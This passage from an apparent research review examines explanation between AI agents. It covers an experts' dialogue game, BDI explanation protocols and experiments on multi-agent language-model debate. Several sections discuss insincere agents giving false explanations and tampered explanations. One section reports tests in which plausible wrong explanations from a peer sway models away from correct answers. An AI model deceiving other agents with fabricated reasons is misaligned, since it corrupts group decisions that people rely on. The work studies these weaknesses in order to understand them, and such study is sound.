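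Twelve of the papers mentioned that experts should learn from one another, and eleven mentioned detailed and open discussion. Six mentioned explanations and clarifications, which are the main feature of the game. Other requirements include quality control of the recommendations, a way to resolve disagreements, equal participation, a coordinator, a record of the discussion and protection of patient privacy.

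They then checked the game against the list, in many cases just by reading the rules. For instance, the game meets the requirement for explanations and clarifications because it has moves for them. This shows the design is complete by its own standard, but doctors might still find the moves unhelpful.

To gather evidence from users, Shaheen and colleagues built a web application and tried it with six final-year medical students in Barcelona, in two groups of three. Each group had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice for a patient with a thyroid disorder, whose data came from a public dataset. The students sat in the same room but could communicate only through the application. For each message, a menu listed the replies the protocol allowed, in everyday wording such as "Can you justify". Requests appeared in red, and the student who received one had to answer it before doing anything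 else. Each group was then interviewed together.

The students thought the application would help specialists communicate, particularly across disciplines. One, who had not yet taken the endocrinology exam, said they learned from the others. Another said that doctors rarely ask one another for justifications because it can seem rude, and that a request feels less personal when the software prompts it. One found it useful that the menu had no "I disagree" option, since a bare disagreement can discourage people. But three of the six wanted to agree in part, which the game does not allow.

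The students also disagreed about the three types of request. Half found them all useful. The others thought asking for a justification sounded aggressive and said they would ask for an explanation instead. None of them cared about the fine distinctions, as long as the other person understood that they wanted reasons.

The distinctions affect which replies the rules allow. If a doctor doubts a diagnosis but politely asks for an explanation instead of saying so, the colleague loses the option of retracting it. A program has no need to be polite, but one that learned from conversations between doctors might pick up the same habit.

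Shaheen and colleagues present their study of six people as an early trial to find problems with the design, citing the rule of thumb that five testers find about 85% of usability problems. The interviews supported only four of the 14 requirements, those on overcoming individual weaknesses in communication, cooperation, open discussion and learning from one another. The students never disagreed during the task, so the study could not show whether the game helps resolve disagreements. It also did not test the quality of the decisions, which Shaheen and colleagues say would require qualified doctors and a real clinical setting.

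The study had no comparison group either. Students with an ordinary chat window might have learned as much from one another and finished sooner. The study's two groups also had slightly different tasks. In the first group, each student received one part of the patient's history. The students found this unnatural, so in the second group one student received all of it.

### What programs would need

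All the participants were people, so the study does not show how programs would play the game. The students could decide for themselves which menu item to choose, but a program needs a method for choosing. Shaheen and colleagues leave that method to future work and suggest that it could build on Black and Hunter's.

Shaheen and colleagues have also not proved that a dialogue always ends. The ban on repeating a move should prevent endless discussion between agents with finite knowledge, but the discussion could still get stuck. A participant may vote to end only if they have no remaining objection, and may pass only after making some other move. An agent that has already stated its objection without persuading anyone therefore seems to have no legal move left. One of the students noticed a milder form of this problem, feeling pressure to speak at every turn even with nothing to add. The researchers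 suggest that a moderator could ensure that discussions end.

Because the game counts silence as agreement, it depends on agents speaking up. If the general practitioner had doubts about the blood tests but did not mention them, the system would report that all three experts agreed. Shaheen and colleagues warn that an unassertive agent can become committed to statements that contradict its own knowledge. They add that the game has no protection yet against uncooperative or malicious agents.

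Language models can choose moves without a handwritten strategy. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), they play a persuasion game that has commitment stores and also allows several moves per turn. The rules limit which replies a model may give, and a separate model labels each sentence as a type of move so that the program can update the stores. This labelling would be delicate in the Experts' Dialogue Game. For example, the label on the endocrinologist's ambiguous question about T3 would decide whether the psychologist was allowed to retract the test.

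## Explanations written for a machine to use

When the endocrinologist cites dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease, a human psychologist can work out what this means for the diagnosis. For a conventional program, someone has to specify in advance what form such reasons will take, what each term means and how the program should use the reasons. Researchers who build BDI agents have started to specify these details.

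### Omicini's case for explaining to other agents

Omicini is concerned with open systems, in which agents of very different designs have to work together. In one example, a legal support system includes neural networks trained on legal databases and logic-based programs that reason from the text of the law. A standard message language lets them communicate, and argumentation methods let each one support its claims. But if they are to build a joint proposal for a human decision maker, Omicini says, they also have to understand one another. The argument runs as follows:

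1. Agents are generally opaque. One agent cannot look inside another to see why it gave an answer.
2. Agents cannot assume that others are sincere. ARCOL, an early message language, assumes that agents say only what they believe, which Omicini considers impractical in open systems.
3. Trust and reputation do not solve the problem, because they work poorly in open, changing systems and become harder to maintain as a system grows.
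4. People share knowledge by putting it into symbols, such as speech and writing. They do this even with intuitions, by constructing a rational explanation for them.
5. Agents should therefore be able to represent their own reasoning in symbols and explain it to other agents.

The fourth step relies on an analogy with people. Omicini warns that analogies can mislead researchers, but thinks comparing agents with human societies has worked well so far. The conclusion requires the most from neural networks, because they do not reason in symbols. Omicini wants each network to have a module that produces a symbolic account of the network's reasoning, but does not say how the module would work.

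### When the explainer may be lying

An agent that may assert things it does not believe may also give reasons it did not use. Insincerity is therefore as much a reason to doubt explanations as to ask for them. Omicini does not discuss false explanations, but several replies are possible.

An agent can check some of the reasons another agent gives without trusting that agent. If one legal agent argues that a contract is void because it breaches a statute, another agent with a copy of the statute can check the argument. This doesn't work for facts that only the explaining agent has, such as what its camera recorded.

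A detailed explanation also gives a lying agent more claims to keep consistent. The recipient could compare the agent's stated goals with what it does next and record any mismatches. But such a record is a form of reputation, which Omicini thinks works poorly in open systems. Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, see explanation as a way to support reputation. For instance, an agent could explain why it rated another as untrustworthy.

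Omicini's argument is therefore most convincing for honest agents that are built differently from one another. Their opacity is reason enough for them to explain themselves, and the points about insincerity and reputation add little. Among agents that might lie, explanations help mainly when the recipient can check them.

### What a program needs from an explanation

Beaumont and colleagues break the engineering problem into five questions, based on an earlier list of requirements for agents that explain themselves. They survey how existing BDI systems handle each question. Most of these systems explain themselves to people, and the paper proposes a strategy for agents.

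| Question | Existing approaches | Proposed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| How does the explainee ask? | A user interface, why-questions or a dialogue | A protocol for exchanging requests and explanations as messages |
| How does the agent collect material for explanations? | Automatically, as it runs | Automatic collection, plus commands that let programmers record more |
| How does it store the material? | As a tree or a log | Identifiers for beliefs, goals and plans, so that a program can look them up |
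| How does it build an explanation? | It retrieves stored material and processes it | Retrieval and processing that programmers can configure |
| How does it communicate the explanation? | A narrative, a dialogue or a user interface | A uniform format that machines can interpret |

The strategies for collecting, storing and processing material would be just as useful for explaining things to people, but a machine receiving an explanation specifically needs the protocol and the uniform format.

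Programs that explain things to each other need a shared format for explanations as well as a protocol for exchanging them. *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023) defines 13 types of message for agents that make recommendations. The explainee can ask why the agent recommended something, ask why it did not recommend an alternative, or say that an explanation was unclear. The protocol leaves the form of the explanations to whoever uses it. This is reasonable when the explainee is a person, as Ciatto and colleagues usually assume, but two programs from different developers could both follow the protocol and still be unable to interpret each other's explanations.

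Beaumont, Yan and Collier (2025), in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, illustrate the need for a shared vocabulary with two self-driving cars. Car A detects a pedestrian on a crossing and brakes. Car B has not detected the pedestrian and asks why. Both are BDI agents, but Car A is programmed in Jason and Car B in ASTRA. Car A's trace contains a perception, a belief, a goal, a plan, an intention and an action, some of them in terms specific to Jason. Car A translates the relevant entries into terms that all BDI agents share. It then replies that it braked because it intended to slow down, and that it intended this because it believed a pedestrian was at the crossing.

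The proposed vocabulary has three levels. Two Jason agents could exchange details specific to Jason, while a Jason agent and an ASTRA agent would use beliefs, goals and plans. A BDI agent and a language-model agent might share only broader notions such as wishes, constraints and ways of doing things. Each translation could lose or distort information. The cars would also need a separate vocabulary for traffic, so that "pedestrian" and "brake" have the same meaning for both.

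Car B also needs a rule for using the answer. Beaumont, Yan and Collier suggest that it could look for a plan of its own that fits the reason, such as braking when it perceives a pedestrian. But Car B has not perceived one, so its programmer has to decide whether it should adopt another car's belief and how much evidence this requires, which none of the five questions covers.

It is also unclear why Car B needs an explanation, since Car A could more quickly announce that there is a pedestrian ahead. Asking "why?" is more useful when the explainer has thousands of beliefs and cannot tell which ones the other agent lacks. The question then picks out the belief that mattered, much as Black and Hunter's shared list prompts an agent to mention a pregnancy. One question Beaumont, Yan and Collier leave for later work is how explanation differs from other communication between agents.

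A machine explainee doesn't need fluent prose. Omicini points out that explaining things to people requires conversational skills that agents did not have in 2020. Language models have since given agents these skills, and they can also read explanations written for people. A long list of reasons doesn't tire or confuse a conventional program, as it may have done to people in Winikoff's experiment. But long explanations still take time to send and process, and they reveal more about the explainer.

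### AskWhy and TellWhy

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) specifies in detail how one BDI agent could ask another for an explanation. The agents use AgentSpeak(L), the language Jason implements. Each plan has a trigger, a context condition that must hold before the agent can choose the plan, and a body, a list of steps. A step can be an action, a subgoal, a check or a change of belief.

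The agents already exchange messages in KQML, a language with message types for telling, asking and requesting. Winikoff and colleagues add two more, AskWhy and TellWhy. An AskWhy message contains a step *x*, its time *t* and, optionally, an alternative *f*. It means "why did you do *x* at time *t* (rather than *f*)?" The asking agent suspends the intention that prompted the question until it gets an answer. The other agent computes an explanation from its trace and returns it in a TellWhy message. If the trace does not contain *x* at time *t*, the explanation is empty.

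An explanation is a set of factors of three kinds, each with a time stamp.

| Factor | Notation | When the method includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | D:(G, t) | At time t the agent adopted a plan for goal G, and the step was part of that plan or of a plan for one of its subgoals |
| Belief | B:(C, t) | At time t the agent believed C, which was a precondition of the step or the context condition of the chosen plan; or C records that the context condition of an alternative plan did not hold |
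| Preference | V:(P₁ < P₂, t) | At time t plans P₁ and P₂ had the same trigger and both context conditions held, but the agent preferred P₂ |

The time in a factor can be earlier than the time in the question, because an agent often adopts a goal several steps before taking the resulting action.

The method leaves out any part of a precondition that the agent's own earlier steps brought about. For example, a robot can only drop garbage if it is holding some. If it has just picked some up, the explanation of the drop does not mention that it was holding garbage.

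When the question names an alternative, the method also removes factors that would have supported the alternative equally well. If the question is why a robot picked up garbage rather than moving on, the explanation should omit the robot's goal of checking every location, since moving on would also have served that goal. This filter comes from Winikoff's work on contrastive explanations, which tested them on people, so it remains open whether programs benefit from shorter explanations.

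When a TellWhy message arrives as the answer to a question, the asking agent stores the explanation temporarily and resumes the suspended intention. It also stores explanations it did not ask for, without changing its intentions. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately leave the next step open. The agent might show the explanation to a person, ask a follow-up question or use it in its own reasoning. Unless a programmer adds a rule for using explanations, the agent would behave the same way whatever the message contained, so by the removal test the explanation has no effect on the result.

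An ordinary "tell" message updates the receiver's beliefs. It would be risky for TellWhy to do the same, because a belief factor gives only what the explainer believed at a certain time. Suppose a second robot learned that the first had believed there was garbage at its location at time 2. If the second robot adopted this as a current belief, it might go looking for garbage that the first had already removed. A safe rule for updating beliefs would have to account for the time stamp, the explainer's reliability and what has happened since.

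### The cleaning robot

The worked example is a robot that checks a series of locations for garbage and takes any it finds to a disposal point. It has two plans for the goal of checking locations. If there is no garbage, it moves to the next location and adopts the same goal again. If there is garbage, it works through several subgoals to pick it up and carry it away. In the trace, the robot moves to the next location at time 1 and picks up garbage at time 2.

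Winikoff and colleagues ask why the agent picked up garbage at time 2, without specifying what it could have done instead. The part of the output they print lists eight factors.

| Time | Factors in the output | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: there is no garbage here | The robot could choose the plan for moving on |
| 1 | Desire: checkslot_rec | This is the plan for moving on, whose last step made the robot check again |
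| 2 | Belief: there is garbage here | The robot could choose the plan for removing garbage |
| 2 | Desires: checkslot_base, take, carry_to, ensure_pick_rec | These lead from the plan for removing garbage down to picking it up |
| 2 | Belief: "there is no garbage here" does not hold | The robot could not choose the plan for moving on again |

Without the time stamps, the explanation would include both a statement that there was garbage and a statement that there was not. A person would probably guess that the robot had moved in between, but a program that added both statements to its beliefs would have a contradiction. An earlier version of the method had no time stamps.

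The names are less helpful. By the formal definition, a desire factor should contain a goal, but checkslot_rec and checkslot_base name two plans that serve the same goal. Another agent could use these names only if it knew this robot's plans, so the explanation still needs the kind of translation that Car A performs.

The output also contains no preference. In Winikoff and colleagues' informal introduction, the robot says that it preferred taking the garbage to the bin over continuing to explore. The formal rule cannot produce this reason because a preference requires both plans to be possible at once, and one needs garbage to be present while the other needs it to be absent. Preferences are also rare in Jason because it tries plans in the order they appear in the program and chooses the first that applies. The method therefore reports a preference in Jason only if someone supplies extra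 information about it. In Winikoff and Sidorenko's study, people valued preferences more than any other part of an explanation. Another robot may not need them, since the failed condition already explains why the first robot did not move on.

### What the method assumes

AgentSpeaX needs a trace that records the agent's beliefs and plans as well as its actions. A companion paper, *The Secret Life of Traces* (Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, 2026), explains that a program that checks whether an agent has broken a rule may need only a list of events. But to explain why an agent went to a restaurant, the trace must also show that the agent was hungry or that the fridge was empty.

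The method makes three more assumptions:

- Each step belongs to only one plan in the trace. If the same action occurs in two plans, programmers have to give the two occurrences different names.
- The explainer knows the preconditions and effects of an action only if someone has stated them. Many Jason programs do not, so their explanations contain fewer beliefs.
- The explainer follows only simple inferences, for example from the belief that a room contains debris to the belief that it is dirty. It does not trace longer or more complicated ones, so an explanation may end with a belief whose own basis is missing.

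The method does not yet fully cover plans that start when an agent gains a new belief. This is a serious gap for inter-agent explanation, since a programmer would naturally make Car A slow down by writing a plan that starts when the car detects a pedestrian. The method also doesn't fully cover sending messages, so an agent may be unable to explain why it told another agent something.

The rules also cause a problem in open systems, because an agent must answer every AskWhy message with all the relevant factors, whoever sent it. A competitor could learn an agent's goals and plans just by asking about its actions. Under these rules, an agent gives up some of the privacy that Black and Hunter wanted from dialogue.

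### Explaining an organisation of agents

An AskWhy message is a question to one agent about one of its own steps. Yan and colleagues describe a case this cannot handle, in which an organisation's productivity falls after some operators postpone a task and a manager follows a new procedure, each for sensible local reasons. None of them intended to lower productivity, and the decline is not a step in anyone's trace, so it would remain unexplained even if each agent explained its own actions perfectly.

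People also explain different kinds of groups differently. They tend to explain a crowd of unrelated shoppers by an outside cause, such as a sale, and a group of friends shopping together by a shared aim, such as wanting to meet. Agents would need to make a similar distinction, because they would find no shared goal if they looked for one behind the fall in productivity.

Who can explain an organisation depends on whether its members know about it.

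| Type of organisation | What the agents know about it | Who can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent, such as an ant colony | Nothing | An outside observer |
| Agent-centred, built up from patterns of cooperation | Each has its own partial picture | Outside observers, and members from their own point of view |
| Designed, with its rules hard-coded into the agents | Nothing they can reason about | The designer or an outside observer |
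| Organisation-centred, with a specification that agents can read | The specification, and as much of the current state as they can observe | The designer, observers and members |

Agents in emergent and designed organisations have no representation of the organisation, so asking each other about it is pointless. In an agent-centred organisation, two honest members may give conflicting explanations. An organisation-centred design is therefore the most promising for explanation between agents.

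An explanation can concern an organisation's purpose, its structure, how it works or its rules. For each of these, it can address what the designers required, what they specified or what is currently true. Some questions are about the design, such as "Why does this team need a supervisor?", and others are about events, such as "Why was this agent sanctioned?" Explaining the reasons for a design requires records of the designers' decisions, which no agent's trace contains.

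Access and confidentiality become more important too. Operators may see only their own tasks, while managers can explain the overall plan. Information about how the organisation works might help an outside agent decide whether to join, but the organisation may have reasons to keep some of it secret. A dedicated component could combine the members' explanations into one. Yan and colleagues note that this raises questions about who is responsible for the combined explanation, how faithful it is and whether an attacker could tamper with it.

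### What exists so far

Much of this work is still at the design stage. Beaumont and colleagues have a simple prototype in ASTRA that collects, stores and processes material for explanations. It lacks the protocol and the uniform format, the two parts that a machine explainee specifically needs. Beaumont, Yan and Collier have outlined the shared vocabulary but not built it, so the exchange between the two cars is hypothetical. The paper on organisations presents ideas but no implementation.

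Ciatto and colleagues have turned their protocol into a reusable software library. A prototype by Yan, Burattini and colleagues generates explanations from the logs of Jason agents, but these explanations are for developers and designers.

Winikoff and colleagues had a working program that computes explanations and software that records traces from Jason. They had not finished the part that converts those traces into input for the explanation program, so they translated the cleaning robot's trace by hand. They also put the question directly to the program, so the example does not show a second robot sending AskWhy or using the reply.

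None of these projects has measured whether agents perform better when they receive explanations. The evaluations that Winikoff and colleagues cite to support their approach tested explanations on people. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, say only that their method "opens the door" to explanations useful to agents. Beaumont, Yan and Collier list how to evaluate inter-agent explanations as an open question.

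A fairly simple experiment could have several cleaning robots share an area under three conditions: exchanging nothing, exchanging plain facts about where they had seen garbage, or exchanging explanations of their actions. Researchers could compare how much garbage each team collected and how many messages it sent. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether the reasons in the explanations helped or only the facts. Adding a robot that gives false explanations would test whether explanation still helps when, as Omicini assumes, agents may be insincere.

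## Do language-model agents gain from exchanging reasons?

For language models, unlike BDI agents, researchers have run many experiments on whether exchanging reasons helps. Most use multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own. These experiments can show whether reasons change the agents' answers and whether the new answers are better.

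### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the method in this form. It needs only prompts, with no extra training and no access to a model's internals:

1. Several copies of a language model answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. A program pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
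3. The program repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The answer that most agents give at the end becomes the group's answer.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent sets up the wrong equation and counts 225 gems. The second works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gives the correct total of 595. After reading this, the first agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it also answers 595. The answer of 560 suggests that the first agent was working with the second's reasoning, since copying the second's answer would have given 595 immediately.

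Du and colleagues used three copies of GPT-3.5, two rounds of debate and 100 questions for each of these tasks:

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths problems | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| One agent that criticises and revises its own answer | 72% | 75% | 58% |
| Vote on separate answers | 69% | 81% | Not tested |
| Debate | 82% | 85% | 71% |

Debate's four-point lead over voting in school maths could easily be chance with so few questions, but its lead in arithmetic is larger. In some debates every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. In others the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

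### Possible sources of the gain

A team of debating agents could beat a single model simply because it produces several answers, so a majority can outweigh one agent's mistake. The agents could also gain from seeing which answer is most popular. Finally, they could gain from reading one another's reasons, which may expose an error or supply a missing step. Only this last gain would show that explanation improves the agents' reasoning.

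To isolate the gain from exchanging reasons, one can compare debates in which agents share answers and reasons with debates in which they share only answers. This applies the removal test to many questions at once. A fair experiment should also include agents that reconsider on their own, because debating gives agents a second attempt, and they may change their answers without learning anything from the others. Du and colleagues tested a vote and a self-critical agent, but not a debate with answers alone.

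### Does voting explain most of it?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a vote on five agents' first answers, using seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 74% for the best form of debate and 77% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate.

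Most of the gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the same form of debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, both average 73% for Qwen, and the vote stays about two points ahead for Llama.

These results contradict those of Du and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two teams' programs extracted final answers differently. When Choi and colleagues first tested Qwen on school maths using Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. The older method had marked some correct answers as wrong, so debate may have looked better because debating made answers easier for the program to read.

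Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on hypothyroidism, the correct diagnosis, and 2 on depression. Each has a 60% chance of being right, so on average three of the five answer correctly. Adding these answers gives weights of 6 and 4, and the chance of being right is still 60%. If four agents happen to answer correctly, the weights become 7 and 3 and the chance rises to 70%. If only two do, it falls to 50%. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right, *S* the total weight and *n* the number of answers read, then

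expected new chance = (*pS* + *pn*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

In this model, debate sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, but on average it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

Voting does better than debate. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 agents, it is right about 98% of the time. Debate can make the vote slightly less accurate. With five agents, a vote after one round of debate would be right 67% of the time, because the agents have read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

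The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every answer an agent reads adds the same weight, whatever reasons accompany it.
- The agents whose answers it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when agents differ or see only some of the others' answers.
- For voting to work so well, the agents' first errors must be independent. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that a vote can lock in a wrong answer when errors are highly correlated, as they may be among copies of one model.

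Under the first assumption, a sound explanation and a bad one have the same effect, so the proof shows what to expect if agents ignore the quality of reasons, not that reasons are useless. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's criticism of what it reads to the model and proves that beliefs then drift towards the truth, provided the criticism favours correct answers on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves something similar for agents that report their confidence, if that confidence tends to be higher when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which debate beats the first vote, again under different assumptions. The theories are compatible, and experiments have to show which one fits a given group of agents.

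Choi and colleagues report that average accuracy barely changed from one round to the next, as expected of a martingale. But their figures seem to start after the agents had read one another's answers once. Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic in the first of these rounds, compared with 81% for the same model working alone. If the figures do start there, the first exchange sharply lowered accuracy, which is inconsistent with a martingale. Results also differ between models. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gave Qwen2.5-3B little advantage over voting but gave the newer Qwen3-4B a lasting one.

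### Answers with and without reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of seeing other agents' reasoning from the effect of seeing only their answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answers: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

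| Condition | Individual accuracy on the disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority on all questions | Units of text (tokens) per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading each other's reasons made individual agents more accurate, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when they reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in group accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, which makes a large benefit unlikely in this experiment. Individual gains may not improve the vote, because an agent that joins an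 already correct majority raises the average accuracy but not the group's score.

The 107 changes in each direction cannot all be attributed to explanations. Many majorities would have shifted without them, because GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers to the disputed questions even when it reconsidered alone.

Reasons also rarely led agents to a new answer. After reading them, agents changed their answers about 2,600 times, but only 38 of these changes were to an answer that no other agent had given. The recoveries that Du and colleagues describe, in which every agent starts out wrong, must have been rare here. Hao and colleagues tested a single exchange among copies of one model, so longer debates or teams of different models might do better.

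*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising copies of Pangu-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on hard maths problems, school science questions and programming. When one copy criticised and revised another's solution, accuracy was 5 to 6 points higher than with a single attempt. Cooperative debate added 0.4 to 3.4 points. Debate between two opposing copies, judged by a third, lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points.

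The reviser also reads another agent's reasons, so its success is some evidence that a single critical reading can help. But Li and colleagues did not test a plain vote or an exchange of answers without reasons. They also found that cooperative debate helped less when the model reasoned at length before answering. The gain on science questions fell from 3.4 to 1.5 points.

### How a wrong explanation can defeat a correct majority

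Suppose three of five agents correctly diagnose hypothyroidism and two diagnose depression. An immediate vote would be right. Instead the agents exchange reasons, and one of the two argues persuasively that tiredness, weight gain and sleeping more are typical of depression. Each correct agent now has a 30% chance of switching to depression, and each wrong agent has a 40% chance of switching to hypothyroidism. (Hao and colleagues measured similar rates, 32% and 40%, after adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer.)

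If the agents decide independently, the vote can stay correct in three ways:

- All three correct agents keep their answer, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343.
- Two of them keep it and at least one of the others switches to it, with a probability of 0.441 × 0.64 = 0.282.
- One of them keeps it and both of the others switch to it, with a probability of 0.189 × 0.16 = 0.030.

The majority therefore stays correct about 66% of the time, even though each agent is more likely to correct an error than to make one. If the wrong explanation is persuasive enough that each correct agent has a 60% chance of switching, the majority stays correct only 32% of the time.

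The same exchange can also correct a wrong majority. If two agents start out right and three wrong, the original rates of 30% and 40% produce a correct vote 54% of the time. At these rates, debate lowers accuracy on three-to-two splits if more than about 61% of them start with a correct majority. With two possible answers and independent errors, more accurate agents start with a correct majority in more of these splits, and the share exceeds 61% when each agent is right more than 61% of the time.

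Hao and colleagues also tested how much more persuasive a wrong answer becomes when it comes with an explanation. They told an agent that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it a message from one peer giving a wrong answer. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates of switching to the wrong answer are higher than in ordinary debates.

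| The peer's message | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| The answer and general text that does not solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong explanation | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Plausible explanations misled all three models most often. Text that only resembled reasoning swayed GPT-4o but made DeepSeek more resistant. The explanations were longer than the other messages, so length may account for part of the effect.

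### Conformity and correction

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate often lowered accuracy. They formed ten different teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared each team's vote on its first answers with its vote after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions per task and repeating the experiment five times.

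All ten teams got worse on common-sense questions, by 0.8 to 8 points. Seven got worse on exam questions, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Six improved on school maths, by up to 4.4 points. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

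Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them. The experiment had no condition in which agents saw only each other's answers or reconsidered alone, so we cannot tell how much of the harm came from bad reasons rather than from conformity to the majority or instability in the agents' answers.

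Conformity can also correct errors. Of Hao and colleagues' agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing their peers' answers without reasons. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents that conform do well when their peers are right. In a test with four artificial peers, agents were right 6% of the time with no correct peers, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. But conformity could not correct about half of the agents that started out wrong and did not correct themselves, because none of their peers had the right answer.

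Discouraging conformity is not enough to improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to conform to be more independent. Those agents made fewer harmful changes to their answers but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. Choi and colleagues estimated what perfect judgment could achieve by never letting an agent change a correct answer. In one form of debate, this raised accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68%. A real system cannot do this because it would need the correct answers in advance. As a practical substitute, they let agents keep any answer that matched the majority's. This improved debate, but its average accuracy remained slightly below that of a simple vote.

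Agents can also argue without conforming or correcting anything. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the team, while those told to be hostile did so in 10% to 19%. Yet an agent's final choice matched its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually endorsed its earlier position a little less strongly after an opposing argument, but kept its answer.

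These models appear to change their positions far less than Hao and colleagues' agents, but the tasks differ. An opinion question has no correct answer, so keeping a position is not a mistake, and Qian did not measure accuracy. The study shows that the amount of disagreement in a conversation is a poor measure of how much the participants influenced one another.

### Where reasons have helped

The largest improvements are on logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Teams, usually of three different models, first proposed a role for every character, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers. Debate raised the share of puzzles the teams solved completely from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six, and from 3% to 36% with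 eight.

In these puzzles, an agent can check another's reasons against the characters' statements, so it doesn't have to trust the explainer or count how many others agree. For example, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role. If one agent calls Rachel a knight and Violet a knave, another can point out that Rachel's statement would then be false, but knights always tell the truth.

This experiment still does not isolate the effect of exchanging reasons, because Wu and colleagues report no condition in which agents worked through the characters one at a time without reading one another's arguments. GPT-5, a stronger model, could also settle ties in the group's final answer, but this cannot explain why individual agents improved, from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles.

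The agents' behaviour offers some further evidence. Agents that followed arguments another model had rated as sound ended up correct more than 90% of the time, while those that did not were usually correct less than 55% of the time. This is only a correlation, since sound arguments tend to support correct answers. Recognising a sound argument also depends on how capable the model is. When most of the group was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34% of the time, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one team.

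Agents may not check answers even when they can. Arithmetic is easy to verify, yet in Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate did much worse than voting on arithmetic problems.

Combining agents with different skills has helped less consistently. Du and colleagues gave 20 maths problems to ChatGPT and Google's Bard. ChatGPT solved 14 alone and Bard solved 11, but together they solved 17 after debating. In Wynn and colleagues' study, debate improved a team with one agent of each kind from 58% to 63% on exam questions, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%, so anyone who knew which model was strongest would have done better to ask only that one. Wu and colleagues found that a mixed team of strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model. A mixed team is more likely to include an agent that starts with the right answer, but the other agents still have to recognise that it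 is right.

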